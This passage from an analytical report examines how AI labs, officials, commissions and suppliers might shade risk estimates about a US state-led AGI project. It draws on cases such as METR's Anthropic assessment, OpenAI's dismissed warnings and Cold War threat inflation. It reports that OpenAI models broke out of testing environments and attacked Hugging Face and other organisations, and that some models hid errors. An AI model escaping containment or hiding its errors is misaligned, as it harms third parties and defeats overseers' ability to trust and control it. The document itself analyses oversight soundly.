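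The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two, and a company that says "not yet" is saying that it hasn't reached the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than, say, a bigger computing budget.

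In early November 2026, Anthropic said in the registration filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published the results of a three-month investigation. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days after the assessment was published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

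Some of that shift must reflect real change, since the models kept improving between August and November. The audience may also explain part of it, because few companies would want to sell shares on the basis of a statement that an outside evaluator had just contradicted. The timing doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

METR's own estimate is also very uncertain. Brinsa reports that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised the team. The benchmark part of the analysis gave about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. So "not yet by a factor of 2" was easy to defend in August. But Anthropic told METR how unsure it was and gave the public a firmer answer. This is a mild form of the shading that the earlier model predicts where the defensible range is wide. It doesn't prove intent to mislead, and a company that wanted to hide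 its uncertainty would hardly have disclosed it to METR.

### How much outsiders can check

METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. METR's staff also thought the company's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR (2026) published one review of the existing text and another that took account of the expected changes. The planned revision suggests that outside review can improve what a lab tells the public.

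A lab still decides how much of the evidence the public sees. In the November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. The company's reason may be sincere, and it is a decent one on safety grounds, but readers cannot tell whether the hidden evidence is more or less worrying than the published part.

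Full publication of an earlier review depended on the company's goodwill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Under a state project, officials could also classify the evidence, which would give people another reason to withhold it that outsiders would find harder to challenge.

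Anthropic has also volunteered unflattering information. In the August report it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlights both disclosures from the 186-page report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of these reports but came round to them because they contained alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. Mowshowitz added the condition that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders cannot rule that out, but the disclosures count against the idea that the company hides whatever it can.

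### Warnings inside OpenAI

The *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about the testing of the company's newest models months before those models caused serious harm. In emails the newspaper saw, the employees said the company wasn't monitoring the models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. The models later broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

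OpenAI disputes the broader picture, saying that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety work faster, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews.

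The emails show that executives heard a specific warning and put the release date first, but not that they thought the risk was large while telling the public it was small. In a crash programme to beat China, the deadline would matter even more, and a manager could give the same reply, citing patriotism as well as profit. The public learned of the warnings only after the attacks, and only because somebody showed the messages to reporters.

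David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, made a similar criticism after leaving. Robinson had helped write the company's framework for handling risk and had overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier-model launches. In an October 2026 article in *The Atlantic*, Robinson wrote that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without enough care, according to a Xinhua report in The Beijing News (2026). A researcher who resigned from Anthropic at about the same time said competition was winning out over safety at AI companies generally. People who resign in protest aren't neutral, but Robinson had seen firsthand how the safety reports were produced.

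A few days after Robinson's article, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

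The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation. A company may have good reasons to control what employees share with outsiders, and METR itself works under rules about confidential information. But the effect on other employees could be much the same whichever account is true. An OpenAI employee who wants to tell an outside evaluator that a risk estimate is too low now has to wonder whether they could be fired for it. Most such understatements come out through emails and insiders, so even a justified dismissal could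 make exposure less likely.

OpenAI does disclose some problems with its own models. In September 2026 it reported six new incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, including some in which the models hid errors, under a new framework for reporting misalignment (The Irish Times, *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'*, 2026). Routine reporting like this is more useful than a general promise of openness, because people will notice if the reports stop.

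### The charge that labs exaggerate

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, thinks the bias is towards overstating the risks. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. On this view, a rich lab can afford licences, audits and safety staff, while a start-up can't, so frightening talk leads to rules that protect the rich lab. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in late 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new legislation.

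In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

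The waiting period would mainly bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a government with power to block training could block Anthropic's. If the company only wanted to burden start-ups, it could have proposed paperwork and left out the waiting period. But a rule that slows every leading lab also makes a rival less likely to overtake, which is useful to a company that is ahead and about to sell shares. Agreement among competitors doesn't establish their motive either, since they might share a fear or just want to spend less on racing each other.

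The choice of rules could also favour one lab over another. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The proposed measure was how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan may well be right, but each company will notice which measure suits its own models, and Sacks is right to be suspicious of rules that the leading firms write.

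Sacks's argument is weaker if the claim is that the labs invent the danger. A lab that exaggerated would sound more alarmed in public than its private evidence justified. Anthropic did the opposite on the speed of its research, where METR could compare its public and private positions. It sounded surer in public than in private that the pace had not yet doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar point about the reaction to METR's findings, arguing that people inside the labs had been saying loudly for some time that what they knew was alarming, and that many listeners had discounted it as marketing.

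Sacks also has an interest in the answer, because an administration that prefers self-policing will find it convenient to believe that the companies' warnings are exaggerated. Basu reports that when the labs signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Sacks could still be right about regulatory capture, and the warnings could still be true even though Amodei owns shares in Anthropic.

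### Alarmed in general, reassuring about their own models

A lab can be candid about AI's dangers in general and still understate those of its own systems, because the two kinds of statement affect the lab differently. If an executive says that AI might cause a catastrophe, the whole industry shares any damage to its reputation, and the executive may seem responsible for saying so. If the same executive says that the company's newest model crossed a danger threshold last month, the company alone may have to delay a product or explain itself to investors. Understatement can also be sincere. People who worry about AI often join a lab because they think it is more careful than the others, and that belief may lead them to judge its models generously.

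Anthropic's record partly fits this. It warned of existential risk in its prospectus while giving the public a firmer "not yet" than it gave METR. But the gap was small, and the company also voluntarily disclosed specific failures. The OpenAI evidence concerns a different issue. The emails record executives choosing speed over a warning, but no public estimate that they knew to be false has come to light. Neither case shows a lab telling Congress that AGI is safer than the lab believes. Lehane's letter comes closest, but it only leaves the risks unmentioned.

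The general warnings are of limited use to a legislator deciding on a state project, because they don't help anyone decide what tests a model should pass or how long to wait between models. For that, Congress needs the details of what happened when a lab tested its last model, including those the lab would rather keep private. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. A subpoena would work better than another round of letters, because a company that ignores a subpoena faces legal penalties, and members of Congress could question witnesses under oath about whatever the company had left out.

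## What national-security officials and commissions stand to gain

Congress would also hear about an AGI project from the officials who might run it. Conflict-of-interest law bars most federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial stake, so these officials would stand to gain less money than a lab's shareholders. But the department that got the project would have a larger budget, more staff and more say over what the labs do. Managing a $100 billion programme is also better for an official's career than managing a $1 billion one, and improves their prospects of a job with a contractor afterwards.

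Officials personally risk less from a bad plan than a company's shareholders and executives do. If a company builds data centres it can't fill, its shareholders lose money and may replace the chief executive. Taxpayers pay when an official overestimates how many data centres the country needs, often after the official has left the job.

Not every official would gain from an AGI project. It would compete with ships and aircraft for money, so an admiral might be very sceptical of the case for it.

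Officials also have more reason to fear some failures than others. Suppose an official must decide whether to back a crash programme. In this invented example, the programme would cut China's chance of getting AGI first from 10% to 5%, but raise the chance of an American lab causing a disaster from 2% to 8%. If the two outcomes would be equally bad for the country, the programme is a mistake, because it removes five percentage points of one risk and adds six of the other.

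The official may see it differently, because someone who argued against the programme would be an obvious person to blame if China won, while blame for an accident would be spread among the lab, Congress and whoever held the job by then. If the official expects only 40% as much blame for an accident as for a Chinese win, the programme removes five points of blame and adds 2.4, so backing it is the safer choice for the official.

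An official in this position has reason to talk up the risk of inaction, which wins support, and no reason to look for risks in the project itself. Secrecy makes both easier. A reporter can't inspect the intelligence behind a claim about a Chinese programme, and would find it just as hard to see test results from a classified American one. In the model of shading above, secrecy lowers the chance that a shaded estimate of either risk will be exposed, but the official wants to push the estimate for inaction up and the estimate for the project down.

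### The bomber and missile gaps

The best-known American case of threat inflation comes from the 1950s. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew ten new heavy bombers past the crowd, then sent them round again with eight more, so observers counted 28. American analysts had little other evidence. In 1956 they forecast a Soviet fleet of about 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for.

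The missile gap followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957. Intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

| Weapon | Forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | About 800 by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 | About four in mid-1961 |

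The United States had dozens of such missiles in 1961, so there was a gap, but in America's favour.

The services' interests clearly influenced their estimates of Soviet forces. The Air Force, Army and Navy could all see much the same secret evidence. Yet the Air Force, which would operate most of the new bombers and missiles, tended to give the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, tended to give the lowest.

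But a lot of the error was honest. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missiles he didn't have, and the Americans had few ways to check until U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Historians still argue about how much Kennedy knew when he campaigned on the missile gap.

Secrecy also delayed the correction. The U-2 photographs showed far fewer bombers than the forecast implied, but Eisenhower couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights. Satellite pictures later helped settle the missile question, and in February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. Kennedy had already campaigned on the gap in the 1960 election.

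A Chinese race to AGI would be harder to verify than a missile force, because satellite photographs of data centres can't show what the people inside are trying to build.

### The US-China commission's evidence

Congressional leaders of both parties choose the USCC's twelve members, who serve part-time and can keep other jobs. The 2024 commissioners included Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton professor; Kimberly Glas, who runs a textile trade association; Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official; and Michael Kuiken, who had advised the Senate Democratic leader on national security.

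Jacob Helberg had the clearest commercial interest in AI. He was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the American military and intelligence agencies. The recommendation would fund AI companies "and others", which could include Palantir even though it isn't a frontier lab, and fear of China is generally good for Palantir's business. Helberg also helped gather the evidence. He co-chaired the February 2024 hearing that the commission's technology chapter draws on, and Luong (2024), then at a Georgetown University research centre, addressed written testimony to him in that role.

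The commissioner linked to Palantir doesn't seem to have been the one who proposed the recommendation. Kuiken told Axios what he said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". Every commissioner then approved the report, including several with no obvious stake in AI.

Helberg made the boldest claim about China, telling Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report's nearly 800 pages and found no evidence for this. He asked why the commissioners had left out solid evidence if they had it, but he did not claim that China wasn't racing.

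The technology chapter supports him. The USCC found that China was having "mixed success" in AI. It cited the chairman of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, who thought Chinese firms were at least two years behind American ones. It also doubted that China could catch up at scale in high-end AI chips on its own with current technology, and discussed how censorship might hold back China's models. Chinese companies have to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives politically "safe" answers.

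Some of the chapter's evidence does suggest rapid progress. By June 2024, analysts rated two Chinese models level with OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures. Beijing planned to increase the country's computing power by 50% in two years, and its main chip fund had just raised another $47.5 billion. This suggests that the government badly wants a strong AI industry, but not that it has a crash programme to build AGI.

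Lovely made a similar point about China's 2017 national AI plan. The plan's 2030 target was a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which looks like an ordinary goal for industrial growth. This is weaker evidence, because a 2017 plan reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024.

He also correctly identified technical mistakes in the chapter. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and call OpenAI "a closed model", though it is a company. The mistakes suggest that no AI specialist read the draft closely, but they are irrelevant to whether China is racing.

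### How the commissioners defended it

Kuiken defended the project without relying on evidence of a Chinese one. He told Axios that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. This argument for insurance looked stronger after January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. Luong, by now on the commission's staff, writes that the gap between the two countries' models narrowed dramatically that year.

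No evidence could count against this argument, because it supports racing whether intelligence agencies find a Chinese crash programme or find nothing and might have missed one. Anyone who defends racing as insurance should also consider how much it would cost and whether racing is itself dangerous.

The evidence since then doesn't fit a Chinese crash programme very well either. By Luong's figures, the largest Chinese training run of 2025 used about a thirtieth of the compute of the largest American one. China's big cloud companies invested less than $40 billion that year, against at least $350 billion for four American firms. The size of the spending gap is uncertain, since another estimate put Chinese spending at $98 billion. Someone who wanted to make China look either close behind or far behind could therefore cite a credible estimate.

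Translation adds to the confusion. Chinese officials often use a phrase that translates as "general artificial intelligence", which Luong explains means broadly capable AI, not necessarily AI that matches people. An American reader who sees "AGI" in a translated Chinese plan may wrongly conclude that the plan describes a race to build it.

Axios also asked the two commissioners about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would take "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", which addresses who should have AGI rather than whether anyone could control it. He did add that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. Asked about regulation, Schriver said he would worry more if the country were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

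Both answers fit the pattern of blame described above. The commissioners were specific about the danger of coming second but vague about the project's own dangers. They may have been sincere, since people who spend their careers studying China will naturally notice Chinese threats first.

The recommendation has so far done its supporters no visible harm, although critics say the evidence for it was thin. Within a month of the report, Trump chose Helberg for a senior post at the State Department, though Helberg had also been a large Trump donor. Schriver and Kuiken are now the commission's chair and vice chair. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on China's use of data and its bid to control the whole chain of AI technology. None of this shows that anyone backed the project to advance their career.

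### Eric Schmidt's two positions

An earlier commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had also pressed the government to hurry. Congress created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. According to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, the general message of its 2021 final report was that the Pentagon had to adopt AI quickly or risk losing the next big war.

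Some of the commission's members worked for companies that would sell the government what the commission recommended. Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, which was then contesting the Pentagon's decision to award Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, was also a member. The government needed people who understood AI, and in 2021 most of them worked for technology companies, so a commission without such conflicts would probably have known less about AI.

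Schmidt's commission put a price on its main research request, asking for $32 billion a year by 2026 for basic AI research and development. The USCC could have done the same for its AGI project, even if only as a range.

FedScoop reported that Schmidt and other leaders of the commission also thought the United States was only a few years from losing its technical lead to China. Three years later, the USCC still found America ahead in chips, compute and models. Schmidt may have exaggerated. But the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022, partly because of warnings like his, and those restrictions may have helped it keep its lead.

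In March 2025 Schmidt argued against an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. They wrote that rivals would respond to a US attempt to gain a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project.

Schmidt has invested in AI and defence companies, and Wang's company sold data to the labs that a crash programme would fund. Both could reasonably have expected to make money from the project they opposed, which is evidence against the view that interests determine what people say.

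Self-interest can still explain part of it. The three also wanted the United States to make more AI chips at home and strengthen its drone industry, and Schmidt has a drone company. Established firms might also prefer many contracts to one giant state-controlled project. And Schmidt didn't exactly reverse himself, because his commission had never proposed a crash programme to build AGI. But if he and Wang had only wanted the government to spend as much as possible on AI, they could have kept quiet.

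### What the departments have said

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The comparison suits the Department of Energy better than any other agency because it inherited the original project's laboratories, including Oak Ridge. The department received the Genesis Mission nine months after Wright's visit.

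Wright was describing a race, though, not asking Congress for an AGI programme. A cabinet secretary at Oak Ridge would be tempted to make the comparison whatever he wanted from the budget. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has been much more explicit about speed. In its AI strategy, a memo to senior leaders issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Critics quote this sentence of the memo most.

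Hegseth's sentence is weaker evidence about AI safety than it first appears, because he didn't define "alignment". If he meant it in the technical sense, he was telling the military to accept models that might not follow instructions. But elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only in the everyday sense of agreeing with a policy, so he may have meant that commanders shouldn't wait until every office agrees.

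His orders are clearer. Hegseth told the Department of War to:

- make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release
- measure how fast its seven leading AI projects deploy their systems, and report the results every month
- base future funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects their missions
- review the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI
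- set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Hegseth asked for no count of accidents or near misses. A programme manager who reads this list will learn that slowness costs money and that there is no penalty for a failure nobody notices. Hegseth also wanted a "wartime approach" to obstacles, including those in testing and certification. That could mean testing faster or testing less, and a manager with a monthly speed target may not care much which.

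Hegseth admitted that moving fast carries risk and asserted that moving slowly carries more. He gave no estimate for either risk, so it's hard to call this an understatement. His claim might be right for some military software, such as an AI tool for sorting supply requests, where an occasional error would mean that someone gets the wrong equipment.

The strategy covers the military's use of models companies have already built, and the Pentagon might not apply the same rules to building AGI. But under the USCC's plan, the defence secretary would give the project its priority rating, and the Pentagon would be an obvious customer. Hegseth also ordered that contracts allow "any lawful use" of a model, so they could include few of the limits Anthropic wanted.

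A writer in Inkstick complained that the Pentagon was treating caution and procedural safeguards as liabilities. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that this was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years. Officials who have already promised acceleration twice may have good reason to be impatient, and the memo repeats a 2021 order about sharing data.

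### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and use. They are also supposed to stop it hacking other systems.
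2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

This is a sensible list, and banks use something similar. A company that did all four things properly would be safer than one that did none. The outside auditor is the most valuable part, because METR's work on Anthropic shows that outsiders can find gaps between what a company says publicly and what it says privately.

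But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The reports go to the company's own board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them or send them to Congress. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that the signatories agreed it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

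In Axios, Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." "Project optimism" is Basu's interpretation, since none of the provisions Mascellino describes calls for it. The interpretation is reasonable, because the signing followed several safety failures at the companies and Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" AI. The vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

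An administration that has promised self-policing needs it to work, or at least to appear to work. If a signatory reported a serious loss of control, it would embarrass officials who had just praised the industry and who might soon be deciding on its contracts. The company would therefore have a reason to play down the incident, even if no one told it to. The problem would be worse inside a state-led project, where officials would be the customer, the sponsor and the source of public information.

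### Reasons to trust officials more

Officials face checks that private labs mostly don't. Congress can refuse them money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes its findings and has reported for decades on weapons that ran over budget. Inspectors general can demand internal records from the agencies they oversee, but have no such general power over private labs. In this respect, a state-led AGI project could be easier to check than the private work it replaced.

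How well this works depends on whether the overseers are strong enough to use their powers. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive requirements set by law, which protects some weapons testing. But in 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half, and Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Also, only people with the right clearances could audit a classified AGI project, and few of them would know much about AI.

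Officials may also know things that critics don't. The USCC received classified briefings in 2024 and could put findings from them in a secret annex, so its published report may not contain all its evidence. The examples it gave of briefing topics included Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's overhead surveillance, but not AI. That doesn't rule out a secret briefing on Chinese AGI, but when Axios asked Kuiken about the project, he didn't hint at one and instead argued against relying on the intelligence agencies.

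Official warnings about Chinese technology have sometimes been correct but ignored. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts this history in a joint report on Chinese AI models, published in November with a classified annex. An official who remembers Huawei has good reason to speak up before the evidence is complete.

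That report describes a different threat from Helberg's. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open models, that Beijing promotes those models to make other countries depend on it, and that ordinary tests may miss their security flaws. Its first group of recommendations is about building American open models good and cheap enough to compete. An AGI crash programme wouldn't obviously help with that, since it would probably keep its best models secret.

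The committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Officials who want to race seldom mention that, if this is true, a faster American programme would give Chinese labs better models to copy, unless it withheld those models from the customers whose money now pays for most of the research.

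## What chip makers and other suppliers stand to gain

Taxpayers' spending on a state-led AGI project would be revenue for its suppliers. If the chips for a data centre cost $60 billion instead of $40 billion, the chip maker would have another $20 billion of sales. Suppliers therefore want the project to be large, but they may not want it to look large, because Congress could refuse to fund a programme with a high price. The best deal for a supplier is often a low price at the start and a much higher one once the government has committed itself.

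### Buying in

Defence contractors have underbid often enough that the government has a name for it, "buying in". The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing, defines this in *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) as "submitting an offer below anticipated costs" and expecting to make up the loss later. The contractor might overcharge for later changes to the contract, or sell the government follow-on work at inflated prices. Both tactics work best when the government would find it hard to switch to another supplier.

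The C-5A Galaxy, a military transport plane, is a well-documented case of a bid that proved far too low. Farbo (2023) gives the figures in *Congress Begins Hearings on Overspending for the C-5 A Galaxy*. In April 1965, Boeing bid $2.3 billion to build 115 planes, Douglas $2.0 billion and Lockheed $1.9 billion. The selection board preferred Boeing's design, but senior officials overruled it and chose Lockheed. In November 1968, an Air Force official, A. Ernest Fitzgerald, told Congress that the overrun would probably reach $2.1 billion. The Pentagon cut the order to 81 planes, which still cost half a billion dollars more than the original 115 were supposed to, or about $30 million a plane instead of $16.5 million.

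The Air Force had designed the contract to prevent this, by making Lockheed commit to a price for development and production together. But the contract also included a formula that gave Lockheed a higher price for the second batch of planes if it overspent enough on the first. If the first batch went more than 30% over its target, the target for the second rose by one and a half times the excess over 30%, and above 40% the multiplier was two. For example, if the first batch ran 38% over, it would be eight points past the 30% threshold, and the target for the second would go up by 12%.

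Farbo calls Lockheed's offer an "apparent underbid", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Engineering problems also raised Lockheed's costs. After wind-tunnel tests revealed too much drag, it had to redesign the wing and nose, then pay for lighter and more expensive metals. It lost about $648 million on the contract, so if it bid low on purpose, the plan failed. Its later conduct looks worse. When extra costs began to appear in its monthly reports in 1966, Lockheed said the original budgets had been mistaken and raised them, which hid the overruns for a while. But this doesn't establish that Lockheed knew in 1965 that its bid was too low.

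The Commission on Government Procurement (1972), which Congress created to study federal buying, found that the problem went well beyond one plane. Officials had been choosing contractors largely on predicted cost "at a time of great technical uncertainty", and buy-ins, where companies bid low to win the contract, had made the results less reliable. An AGI project would have the same weakness, because nobody knows how much compute it would take.

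Under FAR, officials should discourage buying in by getting a price for as much of the programme as they can, either through a multiyear contract priced for the whole quantity or through options with prices set in advance. The multiyear authority that the US-China commission wants could therefore protect taxpayers as well as commit them to years of spending. But officials can get a price for the whole quantity only if they know what it is.

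### What each supplier would sell

| Supplier | What it would sell | How the bill could grow later |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and AMD | AI processors and the networking that links them | New generations of chips that work best with the old supplier's software |
| Cloud and data-centre firms, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Buildings, rented compute and secure sites for classified work | Lease renewals, when moving out would stop the project |
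| Memory makers, such as Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix | The fast memory that AI processors need | Higher prices during a shortage |
| Power companies | Electricity, power plants and grid connections | Extra lines and backup plants |
| Defence software firms, such as Palantir | Software for handling secret data and putting models to military use | Licences and custom work for each new agency |

A regulated American utility can profit from a new power line even if the data centre it serves is never fully used, because the utility generally earns an approved return on what it builds. Other customers may end up paying for the line.

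None of these suppliers has to say what the whole project would cost. A chip maker could give Congress an honest price for chips and leave out the electricity, and a utility could give an honest price for electricity and leave out the chips. Congress could hear five accurate quotes and still underestimate the total, because no supplier has a reason to add them up.

### What suppliers already do for the government

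The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI, gives a good idea of how suppliers approach a large federal AI effort. In October 2026 the White House announced that eleven partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the programme's consortium. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). The total is nearly half of what federal agencies had committed by July.

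Companies that contribute to the Genesis Mission have partly commercial motives. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the contractor Thoughtworks, said in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) that "there is an opportunity cost, and then the revenue will flow". Sengupta added that it was less about money than about building something together.

The pledges are economically similar to buying in, though they don't meet the regulation's definition because a donation isn't a bid. Scientists who spend three years writing software to run on donated Nvidia chips will probably want more Nvidia chips in the fourth year, when the credits run out. A pledge can also cost the donor less than the headline figure. If Nvidia values its $1 billion pledge at list prices, and the chips cost it 30 cents per dollar of sales, it is giving up about $300 million unless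 it could have sold the same capacity to someone else.

Some of the money already goes back to companies. Wilkinson reports that large teams applying for one $293 million round of Genesis funding had to include a private partner. More companies took part in the programme's first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits. Nvidia also helps publicise the programme. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports that Nvidia published a blog post in December in which Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, called the response to Genesis the largest in the department's history.

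Supplying the Energy Department's supercomputers is a more conventional business. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, set out plans for two machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to NNSA (2026). AMD has a $1 billion partnership with the department, announced in October 2025, for two machines at Oak Ridge. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and computing capacity for federal customers.

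These machines are for science, weapons research and ordinary government work, so they don't amount to an AGI project. But they would give the same few companies a large advantage from the start if Congress funded one.

### What Jensen Huang says

On a podcast in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that gloomy talk was scaring people away from investing in AI, including in making it safer. He has a point, since safety testing needs compute too. But Nvidia also stands to gain, because much of any investment in AI goes on chips and Nvidia sells most of the best ones.

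Huang's views on public investment suit Nvidia just as well. He told an audience of government officials in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence, an idea he calls "sovereign AI". A government that followed his advice would very likely become an Nvidia customer, whether or not it believed in AGI. One big American project might even be worse for Nvidia than fifty smaller national ones.

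Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, citing its cheaper power and looser regulation. Within hours he had softened this to say that China was just behind America and that America had to win. He may well believe both statements, but cheaper power and lighter rules in America would also let Nvidia's customers buy more chips.

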